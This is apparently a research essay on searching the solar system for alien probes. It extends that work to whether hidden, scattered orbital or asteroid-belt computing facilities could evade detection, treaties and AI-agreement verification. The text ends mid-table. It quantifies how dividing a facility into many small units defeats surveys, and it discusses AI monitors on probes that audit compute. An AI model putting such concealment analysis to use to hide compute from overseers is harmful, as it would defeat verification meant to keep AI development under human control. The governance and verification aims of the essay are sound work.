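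In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960), Bracewell argued that advanced civilizations would send probes instead of aiming radio beams at distant stars. If the nearest civilization were 100 light-years away, it would have about 1,000 suitable stars within that distance and would not know which to signal. It could send each star a modest probe powered by starlight and carrying "a complex computer" that could converse with anyone it found.

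Bracewell suggested that an alien probe would attract attention by repeating our radio signals back to us. Radio operators in the 1920s had heard unexplained echoes delayed by several seconds. *Looking for Lurkers* (Benford, 2019) notes that radio waves traveling along Earth's magnetic field later proved a better explanation than a probe.

### Stable points near the Moon

A probe might park at L4 or L5, which lie 60 degrees ahead of and behind the Moon in its orbit. Objects can circle these points for long periods with little or no fuel.

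Freitas and Valdes (1980), in *A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects*, photographed both regions with a 76-centimeter telescope in California. They exposed each photograph twice, shifting the telescope slightly in between, so that a real object would appear as a pair of dots and most film flaws would not. Their 90 photographs ruled out anything as large as the Skylab space station (about 25 meters long) in the areas they covered.

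*A Search for Objects near the Earth-Moon Lagrangian Points* (Valdes and Freitas, 1983) describes a second search, which used 137 plates and covered much more sky. Near L4 and L5, it could detect objects 1 to 3 meters wide if they were as reflective as the Moon's surface. At a similar balance point 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, on the side away from the Sun, the limit was 20 to 40 meters. The search found nothing at any of these points.

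### Objects that share Earth's orbit

Benford proposes looking for "lurkers," hidden probes that observe Earth, on small asteroids that orbit the Sun once a year, as Earth does. Such an asteroid would give a probe raw materials, a firm anchor and a regular close view of Earth. His preferred target is Kamoʻoalewa, which is 40 to 100 meters wide and comes within about 5 million kilometers of Earth.

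He recommends measuring the spectra of these asteroids, bouncing radar off them and eventually visiting them. Flat metal surfaces would make a radar echo flicker as the object turned. In 2021 Benjamin Sharkey and colleagues reported that Kamoʻoalewa's spectrum resembles that of weathered lunar rock, which suggests that it is a fragment of the Moon. Kamoʻoalewa is therefore unlikely to be entirely artificial, but this would not rule out a small probe on its surface. China launched the Tianwen-2 spacecraft in May 2025 to collect samples from the asteroid.

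Other researchers have proposed searching the Moon, the asteroid belt, the Kuiper belt beyond Neptune and orbits close to the Sun. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) objects that these researchers can predict little about a probe's size or location without assuming its purpose and how it sends data home. A probe in a crater at the Moon's north pole, for example, could not transmit directly toward the center of the galaxy.

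In *An Infrared Search in Our Solar System*, Papagiannis (1985) planned to search the IRAS survey's data on more than 10,000 objects in the asteroid belt for any that were much warmer than sunlight could make them. IRAS could detect about half a jansky at 12 micrometers, so a machine at 330 K in the belt would have had to radiate roughly 200 gigawatts to appear in its data. The plan suited the space colonies and processing plants Papagiannis had in mind, but it could not have found a probe.

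### How much finding nothing proves

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, calculated how confident we can be that a region contains no probes:

1. They assume that a probe is 1 to 10 meters wide and not deliberately disguised.
2. They estimate s, the share of the region that people have examined in enough detail to detect an object that size.
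3. If a probe is there, the chance that the search missed it is 1 − s. If the images are too coarse, the chance is 1, however much of the region they cover.
4. They choose Θ, the odds against a probe being there before anyone looked.
5. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a probe is still there:

P = (1 − s) / (Θ + 1 − s)

The table applies this formula to their rough estimates of s. Most of those are upper limits, so the remaining chances could be higher.

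| Region | Share searched | Chance of a probe, starting from 50% | Chance of a probe, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70–100% | 0–23% | 0–0.03% |
| The Moon | Up to 50% | 33% | 0.05% |
| Mars | Up to 10% | 47% | 0.09% |
| Asteroid belt, Kuiper belt and Earth-Moon balance points | Up to 0.1% | 49.97% | 0.0999% |

Beyond the Moon, the results are almost the same as the starting assumptions. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu mostly start from a 50 percent chance because nobody knows the true odds, but this choice is less neutral than it looks. If each of ten regions had an independent 50 percent chance of containing a probe, the chance that all ten were empty would be less than 1 in 1,000. The calculation is therefore better for measuring how incomplete the searches are than for estimating how likely probes are to exist.

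New surveys will not quickly change this. A dark object 10 meters wide near Earth's orbit absorbs about 107 kilowatts of sunlight and re-emits it as heat, which NEO Surveyor could detect from at most about 9 million kilometers away. In a year, a sphere of that radius moving with Earth would sweep through less than 0.05 percent of the space inside the outer edge of the asteroid belt. The detection range for a one-meter object would be a tenth as long.

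### Photographs of the Moon

The formula also assumes that anyone who photographs a probe will recognize it. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu acknowledge that a 10-meter satellite and a 10-meter boulder would look similar in images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which at their sharpest have pixels half a meter wide. If people recognized only half the probes they photographed, the Moon's 33 percent in the table would rise to 43 percent.

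The orbiter has taken more than two million high-resolution images, too many for people to inspect closely. In *A Machine Learning Based Search for Lunar Anomalies*, Kelahan, Angerhausen and colleagues (2026) tested software that learned what ordinary lunar ground looks like from 52 million small patches, each about 32 meters wide. The software redraws each new patch and gives a high score to those it redraws badly.

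The researchers tested the software on images of 13 known landing and crash sites. It gave high scores to most of the patches containing human hardware and ranked them about three times as well as chance. However, volcanic pits scored higher than the spacecraft. Two rocks that enthusiasts had flagged as strange also scored high. The software can therefore shorten the list of images that people need to check, but it cannot tell a machine from unusual geology.

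Even a known spacecraft can be hard to find. The Soviet lander Luna 9 reached the Moon in 1966, and nobody knows exactly where it is. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Say They May Have Found a Long-Lost Lunar Lander* reports two candidate sites. A person found one by matching the landscape in Luna 9's photographs, and the other came from machine learning.

Searches have found no candidate alien artifacts on any surface in the solar system, according to *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (Henrique, Sheikh and Fields, 2026). But nobody has yet calculated what sizes and numbers of artifacts the existing images rule out.

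### Reflected sunlight and artificial light

In *Detection Technique for Artificially-Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond*, Loeb and Turner (2011) proposed a way to test whether an object too distant to photograph in detail produces its own light. Far from the Sun, the sunlight an object reflects fades as 1/D⁴, where D is its distance, while the light it emits fades as 1/D².

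The next table applies this to an object whose orbit takes it between 30 and 50 AU from the Sun.

| Distance | Reflected sunlight | Own light |
|---|---|---|
| 30 AU | 100% | 100% |
| 35 AU | 54% | 73% |
| 40 AU | 32% | 56% |
| 50 AU | 13% | 36% |

The object takes about 126 years to travel from 30 to 50 AU, but astronomers need not wait that long. At its fastest, it moves outward by about 2.5 AU in ten years, the planned length of the Rubin Observatory's survey. Over that time, its reflected light would fade by 24 percent and its own light by 13 percent. Rotation and changing viewing angles can alter an object's brightness by a similar amount, so astronomers would need many measurements over several years to average out those effects.

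The test works only for very bright lights. Loeb and Turner estimate that Tokyo's lights would appear at about magnitude 24 from 30 AU, which is at Rubin's limit. By their figures, that much light takes roughly 50 gigawatts of electricity. They acknowledge that finding nothing "would have no clear meaning," because the lights could be underground or shielded.

A data center would look like a natural object in this test because its visible light is reflected sunlight and its own emission is infrared. Measuring its heat would distinguish it from one only if it had its own power source. A solar-powered computer generates less electricity as it moves away from the Sun, so its heat would also fade as 1/D⁴.

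### Spacecraft mistaken for asteroids

Astronomers have accidentally tested their ability to recognize machines by finding human ones:

- **J002E3.** The amateur Bill Yeung discovered this object circling Earth in September 2002. Its orbit traced back to a position near Earth in 1971, and its spectrum matched white paint containing titanium dioxide. It was almost certainly the third stage of the rocket that launched Apollo 12 in 1969.
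- **2020 SO.** The Pan-STARRS survey in Hawaii discovered this object in September 2020. Sunlight pushed it too strongly for it to be solid rock, and its orbit led back to Earth in September 1966, when NASA launched the Surveyor 2 lunar probe. Vishnu Reddy and colleagues then found that its spectrum matched that of another Centaur rocket stage that had been in orbit since 1971.
- **2018 CN41.** On January 2, 2025, the Minor Planet Center listed this object as a new near-Earth asteroid. The center withdrew the listing within a day, after observers noticed that the orbit matched that of the Tesla Roadster SpaceX launched in 2018.

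The Centaur stage is about 10 meters long, at the upper end of Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu's range, and it went unnoticed for 54 years. Its discovery suggests that current surveys can find a machine of that size when it comes close to Earth, and that astronomers can recognize it if they observe it further.

In all three cases, however, a matching launch was an important clue. An alien probe would have no launch record. It might still have a metallic spectrum and drift under the pressure of sunlight, but investigators would probably suspect a forgotten human rocket first.

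### Flashes on old photographic plates

One way to avoid confusion with human spacecraft is to search images taken before October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. *A glint in the eye* (2021) explains that a shiny object in orbit could flash briefly as it turned in the sunlight. On a long exposure, that flash would look like a star that appears in only that image.

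In 2021 Beatriz Villarroel and colleagues reported nine such points on one photographic plate taken at Palomar Observatory in California on April 12, 1950. Hambly and Blair replied in 2024 that the points were narrower and rounder than stars and were probably flaws in the plate's coating. Villarroel, Solano and Marcy (2025), in *On the Image Profiles of Transients in the Palomar Sky Survey*, countered that a flash shorter than a second should look sharper than a star, because air turbulence and tracking errors blur a star throughout the exposure.

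#### The missing flashes in Earth's shadow

Villarroel's team then examined 107,875 unexplained points on the Palomar plates. Objects in Earth's shadow cannot reflect sunlight, so if many of the points were reflections, fewer should appear there. The team found such a shortage for objects about 42,000 kilometers from Earth's center, the distance of geosynchronous orbits.

Doherty (2026), in *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit*, also found fewer points in Earth's shadow than expected (0.46 percent rather than 1.4 percent). Doherty's totals match the team's catalog, so the replication checks the analysis but adds no new observations.

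In *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, Watters, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found no significant shortage in two related datasets. They also concluded that a reported link between the flashes and nuclear weapons tests disappears after accounting for which nights the telescope was observing.

Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026), in *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, replied that the critics' sample of 4,866 points was too small. Their own result was 7.6 standard deviations from chance after they corrected for the plates' sky coverage. With 4,866 points, the same effect would reach only about 1.6 standard deviations, too weak to distinguish from chance. They also estimated that up to two-thirds of their own points could be false, but argued that plate flaws should be no rarer inside Earth's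 shadow than outside it.

The reply gives a good reason not to treat the smaller sample as a refutation, but its own figure of 7.6 may be too high. Flaws can cluster on particular plates, so the points are not all independent. The expected 1.4 percent corresponds to only about ten plates' worth of sky. If the number of flaws per plate typically varied by as much as the average, ten plates could easily have 30 percent too few by chance. Using only points near plate centers, the team found a shortage of about that size, with a significance of 2.6 standard deviations.

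#### Evidence that some flashes were real

Busko (2026), in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates*, reports that the points on the plates have the slight distortion that a telescope's optics give to off-center light. Plate flaws would not naturally have this shape. This supports the view that at least some of the points came from light in the sky, but Busko says it does not establish what produced the light.

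If the flashes came from orbiting objects, today's tracking networks might not find those objects. A flat mirror 10 centimeters wide in geosynchronous orbit could flash at about magnitude 6. Half a second of that light would leave a starlike point on a 50-minute exposure, but the mirror would usually be too small to track at that distance.

Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, propose searching Earth's shadow with modern telescopes, because satellites there cannot reflect direct sunlight. They found some uncatalogued events but treated them as a reason for larger searches, not as evidence of probes.

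### The interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS

In July 2025 astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space. Avi Loeb, who had proposed the brightness test with Turner, suggested that it might be artificial, partly because its path lay within about 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit. NASA and most astronomers identified it as a comet because it released dust and gas, including water vapor and carbon dioxide.

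Several radio telescopes searched 3I/ATLAS for artificial signals. Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, found none above about 0.1 watts on December 18, 2025, the day before its closest approach to Earth. Li, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST*, used a 500-meter telescope in China on four dates and set an upper limit of about 0.003 watts on the power of any such signal, far less than a mobile phone can transmit. *Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) notes that searches with the Allen Telescope Array in California and MeerKAT in South Africa also found no credible signals.

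These are very strict limits on radio transmitters that were broadcasting in all directions at the frequencies and times the telescopes observed. They do not rule out a silent probe or one that used a narrow laser beam aimed elsewhere. If the comet's solid core is about a kilometer wide, it could also have hidden the heat of a one-megawatt computer, as an asteroid of that size can.

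## Computation divided among many small units across the solar system

A comet or asteroid a kilometer wide can mask the heat of a one-megawatt computer, but not a one-gigawatt computer. An owner who wanted a gigawatt of hidden computing might build a thousand one-megawatt units and scatter them across the solar system. Each unit would be very faint, but searchers would have a thousand chances to find one. Signals between distant units would also take minutes.

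### How division shortens the detection range

If N equal units share a total power P, each sheds P/N. A telescope whose faintest detectable light is S, in watts per square meter, can detect one unit from as far away as:

range = √(P / (4πNS))

Splitting a facility into N units therefore divides each unit's brightness by N and its detection range by the square root of N. The table applies this to one gigawatt of heat from 330 K radiators, starting from NEO Surveyor's range of 4.5 to 7.1 AU for a single source. These ranges and the later probabilities are calculated from the telescope's expected sensitivity and do not come from a published study.

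| Units | Heat per unit | NEO Surveyor's range | Dark asteroid with the same heat, 1 AU from the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 GW | 4.5–7.1 AU | 970 m wide |
| 50 | 20 MW | 0.64–1.0 AU | 140 m |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 0.14–0.22 AU | 31 m |

### Rocks that give off as much heat

Small units have far more natural look-alikes than large ones. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a population model, estimates that 307,000 to 427,000 near-Earth asteroids are larger than 30 meters. The range is wide partly because NEOWISE detected few asteroids smaller than 100 meters. Even the lower estimate is about 300 asteroids for each of the thousand units.

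Astronomers have cataloged only a small share of these rocks. The *Newsletter December 2026* of ESA's NEO Coordination Centre counts 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes. Even if all of them were larger than 30 meters, they would make up at most 14 percent of the total in *NEOMOD 3*. Observers discovered 2,698 in the first 11 months of 2026. At that pace, finding the rest would take roughly a century, though the Rubin Observatory and NEO Surveyor should speed up the search.

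Estimates of the number of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 meters range from about 20,000 in *NEOMOD 3* to 30,600 in *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 11,373 of these as discovered. It also lists 874 larger than a kilometer, with about 50 left to find.

| Units | Near-Earth asteroids at least as large as the match | Share already cataloged |
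|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 900 | About 95% |
| 50 | 20,000–31,000 | 37–57% |
| 1,000 | 307,000–427,000 | At most 10–14% |

A new near-Earth object as bright as the single gigawatt facility would be a rare discovery that many astronomers would want to study, while one as bright as a one-megawatt unit would be among thousands found that year. The fainter object would also be hard to study, because near-Earth asteroids under 150 meters fade quickly after discovery (Ngwane, Erasmus and colleagues, 2026, *Taxonomic Distribution of the Small Near-Earth Asteroid Population*).

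### Much fainter objects in a tiny patch of sky

Most surveys look for asteroids in individual images, so they miss any that are too faint to show up in one. Burdanov, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *JWST sighting of decameter main-belt asteroids and view on meteorite sources*, used a method called synthetic tracking to find fainter ones:

1. Take many images of the same patch of sky.
2. Guess a speed and direction, and shift each image to cancel that motion.
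3. Add the images together. If the guess is right, the object's light builds up in one spot.
4. Repeat for a wide range of speeds and directions.

They applied it to 93.5 hours of James Webb Space Telescope images of a star with planets, taken at a wavelength of 15 micrometers. The images contained 139 previously unknown asteroids, most likely 10 to 500 meters wide and in the main belt. The faintest measured about 0.5 microjanskys. A one-megawatt unit at 330 K would be that bright from about 4.8 AU away, so Webb could detect one in the asteroid belt if it crossed the telescope's view.

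That field of view was less than two arcminutes on a side, so searching the sky within 10 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit would take about 11 million such fields. At eight hours each, one telescope would need more than 10,000 years.

Webb might also record a unit without anyone recognizing it. The new objects stayed in view for eight hours at most, too short to determine their orbits. Burdanov and colleagues estimated the distances by assuming that the objects belonged to the same populations as known asteroids in that part of the sky. Under that assumption, a small warm machine in the belt would be mistaken for a colder rock several tens of meters wide. A second measurement at a shorter wavelength could distinguish the two.

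### The chance of finding at least one unit

If a search has a probability p of finding any given unit, and the units' chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one of N units is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1 percent, this is 39 percent for 50 units and almost 100 percent for 1,000. But p also falls as the units get smaller. The next table shows how likely the units are to be within NEO Surveyor's range at one moment, ignoring the limits on where the telescope can point. It assumes the owner scatters them evenly through a disk around the Sun that is 1 AU thick and reaches the outer edge of the asteroid belt, at 3.3 AU.

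| Units | Chance that a given unit is in range | Chance that at least one is in range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 100% | About 100% |
| 50 | 3–8% | 78–99% |
| 1,000 | 0.04–0.14% | 30–75% |

Dividing a facility into many small units therefore hides its size much better than its existence. If there were 1,000 units, the telescope would have a fair chance of detecting one but would typically miss more than 99 percent of the computing. Over several years, more units would drift into range.

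Astronomers could detect a unit but mistake it for an asteroid. For near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 meters, Mainzer and colleagues use an expected completeness of 82 percent after five years. If the same percentage applied to fifty 20-megawatt units in similar orbits, about 41 would enter the catalog as asteroids. If astronomers had a 1 percent chance of recognizing each cataloged unit, they would have a 34 percent chance of recognizing at least one.

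#### When the chances are not independent

The formula can overstate the risk of detection when an owner chooses orbits carefully. The main belt begins about 2.1 AU from the Sun, so a telescope near Earth never comes within about 1.1 AU of a unit in a circular orbit there. That is at least five times the distance at which NEO Surveyor could detect a one-megawatt unit. The survey would miss all 1,000 units for the same reason, and adding more in such orbits would not make detection more likely.

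The formula can also understate the risk, because one mistake could expose every unit. An employee might leak the plan, or investigators might trace one unit to a factory that made the rest. If the probability of such a shared failure is q, the chance of finding at least one unit becomes:

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^N

When q is 5 percent, the risk never falls below 5 percent, no matter how faint the units are. Astronomers who recognized one unit would also learn its temperature and color, and could search old images for others like it.

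### Getting the units there

Dividing the computation among many units does not reduce the total mass the owner has to launch. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, the figure from Forethought's slower scenario, each one-megawatt unit would weigh 41 tonnes. Moving a unit from low Earth orbit to a circular orbit in the middle of the asteroid belt would take about 15 months and a total change in speed of nearly 10 kilometers per second.

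With methane engines like Starship's, each unit and its propellant would weigh about 13 times as much as the unit alone. Delivering all 1,000 units would take roughly 3,700 Starship launches, compared with 274 for a gigawatt in low orbit. Electric thrusters could cut the propellant to about the mass of the unit, but the trip would take longer.

Observers would notice so many launches, since few rockets travel that far today. Building the units in space would avoid most of those launches, but nobody can do that yet. Each unit would also need its own engine, navigation and communications equipment, while the computers in a single large facility could share one set.

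### Communication beams

The units would have to receive instructions and send back results. NASA's Psyche spacecraft has tested a suitable laser, which sends about 4 watts through a 22-centimeter telescope. At 1 AU, the beam spreads to a spot about 1,000 kilometers wide. Inside the spot, the laser light is about a million times stronger than the heat from a one-megawatt unit at the same distance. An observer outside the spot would receive almost none of the laser light.

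Beams between units would therefore rarely reveal them, but a beam to Earth could if someone else had a suitable receiver inside the spot. Radio would be riskier, because a beam from a three-meter dish at 32 gigahertz would be about 470,000 kilometers wide after 1 AU, wide enough to cover the whole Earth.

### What the delays allow

No technology can shorten the time light takes to travel a given distance. The table gives the delays at the shortest and longest Earth–Mars distances reported in The Space Review.

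| Link | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites 1,000 km apart | 0.003 seconds | 0.007 seconds |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 3–22 minutes | 6–45 minutes |
| Earth to the asteroid belt | 9–36 minutes | 18–72 minutes |
| Opposite sides of the belt | Up to 55 minutes | Up to 110 minutes |

If the owner spread 1,000 units evenly across the asteroid belt, neighbors would be about 0.14 AU apart, and a signal would take about 70 seconds to travel between them.

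Even near Earth, scattered satellites are better suited to answering separate requests than to training a large model, because training requires thousands of chips to combine their results at every step. Current laser links near Earth carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, according to Forethought, and the advantage of separate requests grows with distance. Users could not chat with a model in the asteroid belt, but they could send it a problem that takes days to solve.

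If two units 1 AU apart trained a model together in 100,000 steps and exchanged results after each one, they would spend 1.6 years waiting for signals. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a training method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, and tested it on small language models. With an exchange every 500 steps, the two units would wait 28 hours in total.

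The amount of data would then be the main obstacle. In April 2024, the laser on the Psyche spacecraft sent 25 megabits per second from 226 million kilometers away. At that rate, sending a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take about a week, so 200 exchanges would take four years. Larger lasers and telescopes would raise the rate but add mass.

An owner who wanted to train models might therefore prefer fewer, larger units. The 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama 3 drew at most about 11 megawatts, not counting other equipment. A 20-megawatt unit could probably do a similar training run, while a one-megawatt unit with the same type of chip would need well over ten times as long. The choice between 50 units and 1,000 thus depends partly on how much usefulness the owner would give up to hide the computers better.

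### Whether anyone could oversee a settled solar system

Some writers on the long-term future worry about who will control resources in space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to take unowned resources in the solar system. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post, lists a slow and stealthy buildup of space industry as one way a country might come to dominate. The careers organization 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, but fewer than five research it with the long-term future in mind.

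The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that settling space would be dangerous because nobody could govern it well. According to *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, he thinks the geography of space would make it impossible to unite separate colonies under one government. He fears wars between colonies and the use of redirected asteroids as weapons.

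In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022) replies with a concept from Deudney's own book, "effective distance", which measures how far apart two places are by how long a message takes to travel between them. A message reaches Mars in about 20 minutes at most and Pluto in about five hours, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. Crawford argues that if a federal government could work in the early United States, one could work across the solar system. He wants every colony to belong to a federation from its founding.

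Crawford's comparison works for sending laws and orders, but less well for enforcing them. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that authority once traveled only as fast as a person could. In 1787 an official could get from New Hampshire to Georgia about as fast as a letter. An order can now reach the asteroid belt in 36 minutes or less, but an inspector on the 15-month route would arrive long after the owner had learned of the visit. A federation also couldn't govern facilities it didn't know about.

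Finding the other units would depend on how many telescopes a civilization built. The argument that nothing can hide in space assumes a civilization with sensors throughout the solar system. Keeping every one-megawatt unit in the asteroid belt within range would take roughly 400 to 1,700 telescopes like NEO Surveyor, about as many as there are units in the example. NEO Surveyor costs more than $1 billion, though mass production would make later copies cheaper.

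Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes instead that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that would enforce a short list of rules and could audit how the colony used its computers. The audit would have to be local, because computers running very different programs would probably look about the same from space. The paper mainly concerns other stars and galaxies, from which news of a violation could arrive thousands or millions of years too late to punish anyone.

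Signals cross the solar system in hours, so violations could still be punished from a distance. An outside observer would have the same trouble telling what a computer was doing, but a monitor on board could solve that. Forethought acknowledges that identical monitors could share a dangerous flaw, and says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the monitors would enforce only the agreed rules. The plan also requires someone to check every spacecraft before it leaves, since a unit that left in secret would carry no monitor.

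## Registration, inspection and treaties: what the law lets states check

No law requires a spacecraft to carry a monitor, and no country has a right to look inside another country's satellite before launch. But governments are responsible for what their companies do in space and must publish a few facts about each object they launch. An outsider can usually learn from those facts which government is responsible for an orbital data center, but almost nothing about how much it computes.

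### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The United States, Russia and China have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the foundation of space law. The United Nations (2002) published it with four later space treaties, none of which restricts computing. The table lists the articles that could help someone check on a data center.

| Article | What states must do | Use to an outside observer |
|---|---|---|
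| VI | Take responsibility for their companies' activities in space, authorize them and supervise them continually | Shows which government has to answer questions |
| VIII | Keep jurisdiction and control over the objects they register | That government's laws apply on board |
| IX | Consult others before an activity that could cause harmful interference | Could start talks about heat that spoils infrared astronomy |
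| X | Consider requests to observe the flight of objects they launch | Allows a request, which the launching state can refuse |
| XI | Describe their activities to the UN, the public and scientists, as far as "feasible and practicable" | May yield a general description |
| XII | Open their facilities on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other states | Allows a visit, but not to a satellite |

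Article XII is the only part of the Outer Space Treaty that lets one state's representatives visit another's facilities. It covers "all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" on the Moon and other celestial bodies, which most lawyers take to include asteroids. Visitors must give reasonable notice, and access is reciprocal, so a state could turn away visitors from a country that refused its own. Article XII would therefore apply to a computer inside an asteroid, although the trip there might take more than a year, but not to a data center orbiting 700 kilometers above Earth.

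The Outer Space Treaty's best-known prohibition is Article IV's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but the treaty gives nobody the right to open a satellite and look for one. Governments have relied on their own intelligence instead.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by requiring its members to report the purpose, location and orbit of each mission to the Moon or another celestial body in the solar system as soon as possible after launch. A member with a station there must also confirm every year whether the station is still in use and whether its purpose has changed. These annual statements would help states check on data centers, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined the agreement, and it does not cover orbits around Earth.

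### What the UN register contains

Under the Registration Convention, which took effect in 1976, a state that launches an object into orbit or beyond must list it in a national register. It must also send the UN five kinds of information for a public register:

- the name of the launching state or states
- a designator or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- the orbit's period, tilt, highest point and lowest point
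- the object's "general function"

The orbital data in the register are not enough to find a satellite. An orbit's highest and lowest points determine its period, so the register gives only three of the six numbers needed to describe the orbit. It leaves out which way the orbital plane faces and where the satellite is at a given time. SpaceX's representative layout puts nearly all of its satellites into four of the six permitted altitude bands, about 250,000 in each, so many would have nearly identical entries.

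The Registration Convention doesn't require states to report a satellite's mass, power, size or owner. They must report its "general function", but the convention doesn't define the term, and states tend to answer broadly. Russia has described many military satellites only as carrying out assignments for its defense ministry. A state could truthfully register an orbiting data center as a communications satellite if it also relayed messages.

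States must send registration information "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline, and entries often arrive months after launch. Governments have registered nearly nine in ten of the satellites and probes launched so far, but they can leave out the ones they most want to hide. The United States, for example, never acknowledged the inspection satellite Prowler.

Under Article VI of the convention, a state can ask others for help identifying an object that has caused damage or may be hazardous, and countries with tracking networks must respond as far as they can. A quiet data center would probably not qualify, because its computing endangers nobody.

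Hardware made in space could escape registration. The Registration Convention applies to objects "launched into Earth orbit or beyond", and a computer built on an asteroid and never moved would not clearly meet that description. The Outer Space Treaty recognizes ownership of objects constructed on a celestial body but does not require anyone to register them.

### What national licenses add

Most available detail about private satellites comes from national licensing, which governments use to meet their duty to authorize and supervise them. The FCC requires a report on Starmind twice a year. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the reports must include how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered the atmosphere and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. These items would help outsiders compare SpaceX's fleet with tracking data,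 but none of them covers the number of chips, the power they use or the work they do.

In July, the FCC (2026) also adopted rules that require satellite operators to share data for space situational awareness (knowing where objects are and where they are going). The rules should make satellites easier to follow, but they address collisions rather than computing.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US commercial launches, learns more about the hardware because it reviews payloads before they fly. Under rules it adopted in 2020, applicants describe a payload's function, dimensions, weight, owner and any encryption it will use. These details would greatly improve an estimate of computing power based on launched mass, but the FAA does not routinely publish them. It also does not review the US government's own payloads.

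#### Radio filings and laser links

Radio filings have been one of the better public sources of information about satellites. Before operators use a frequency, their governments file the details with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use. The filings describe the planned orbits, the number of satellites and the strength of their signals, often years before launch. The range of frequencies filed also limits how much data a satellite can send by radio.

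Laser links remove most of this information, because the union's rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz and satellite lasers operate at roughly 200,000. Starmind will use radio only as a backup to its lasers, in bands that CircleID gives as 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz for signals to the ground and 28.6 to 29.1 for signals to the satellites. The filing therefore shows that the satellites exist, but not how much data they exchange. An operator without a backup radio might not need to file at all, though it could lose a satellite whenever the laser failed.

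### Precedents from arms control

Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem, because neither superpower would let the other's inspectors roam its territory. They relied on "national technical means", which are a government's own satellites, radars and other sensors. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's sensors when they were used to check compliance, or to impede those checks by deliberate concealment.

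A ban on concealment would suit orbital data centers well because observers would only have to show that someone was hiding or faking heat, which is easier than showing what the chips were doing. The ban could prohibit hiding a radiator behind a shield or warming an idle one with heaters, even if the computer on board was legal. But it would last only as long as the treaty containing it, and two earlier treaties with such bans have ended. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

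National sensors also leave most countries dependent on the few that have them. Dorn's *International Surveillance and Canada* notes that American surveillance satellites helped verify arms agreements, but the UN had no access to their data and even Canada did not receive it regularly.

In a memorandum to the UN, the French government (1978) proposed an international satellite monitoring agency, which would have used observation satellites to help every country that needed to check a disarmament agreement. According to Dorn (1986), in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*, the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea, but both superpowers were among the 18 states that abstained. The agency never came into being. Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, argued for reviving the proposal with civilian as well as military satellites.

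Canada then studied a project called PAXSAT. *PAXSAT*, an account of the project, describes it as a smaller form of the French plan that more governments might accept. One design, PAXSAT A, would have observed other satellites from space. Spar Aerospace's *PAXSAT 'A'* (1985) examined the idea for Canada's foreign ministry, but Canada never built the satellite.

Part of both plans is now out of date because private companies sell tracking data and close-up pictures of satellites. A small country could buy some of the evidence that France wanted an agency to collect, but interpreting it is still difficult. Inspectors under past treaties could count missiles or bombers. Space weapons are hard to define, according to an Aerospace Corporation study described by Breaking Defense (2024), because most satellite technology has both civilian and military uses. The study still concluded that verification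 was possible. A limit on computing power would avoid some of the difficulty, since negotiators would have to agree on a number of chips or watts instead of an owner's intentions.

### Checking an agreement on AI

Researchers have recently proposed ways to verify agreements that limit powerful AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A verifier would have four tasks:

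1. Confirm that declared AI models and their outputs were produced as claimed.
2. Confirm that the models, data and code have the required properties, for example by running safety tests.
3. Account for all the computing done in known data centers.
4. Make sure nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

Heat, launch records and tracking are mainly relevant to the fourth task. The paper's summary does not discuss orbit, and it treats satellite images as a supplement to six "layers" of verification. The table lists those layers and how each might work on an orbital data center.

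| Layer | How it works | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
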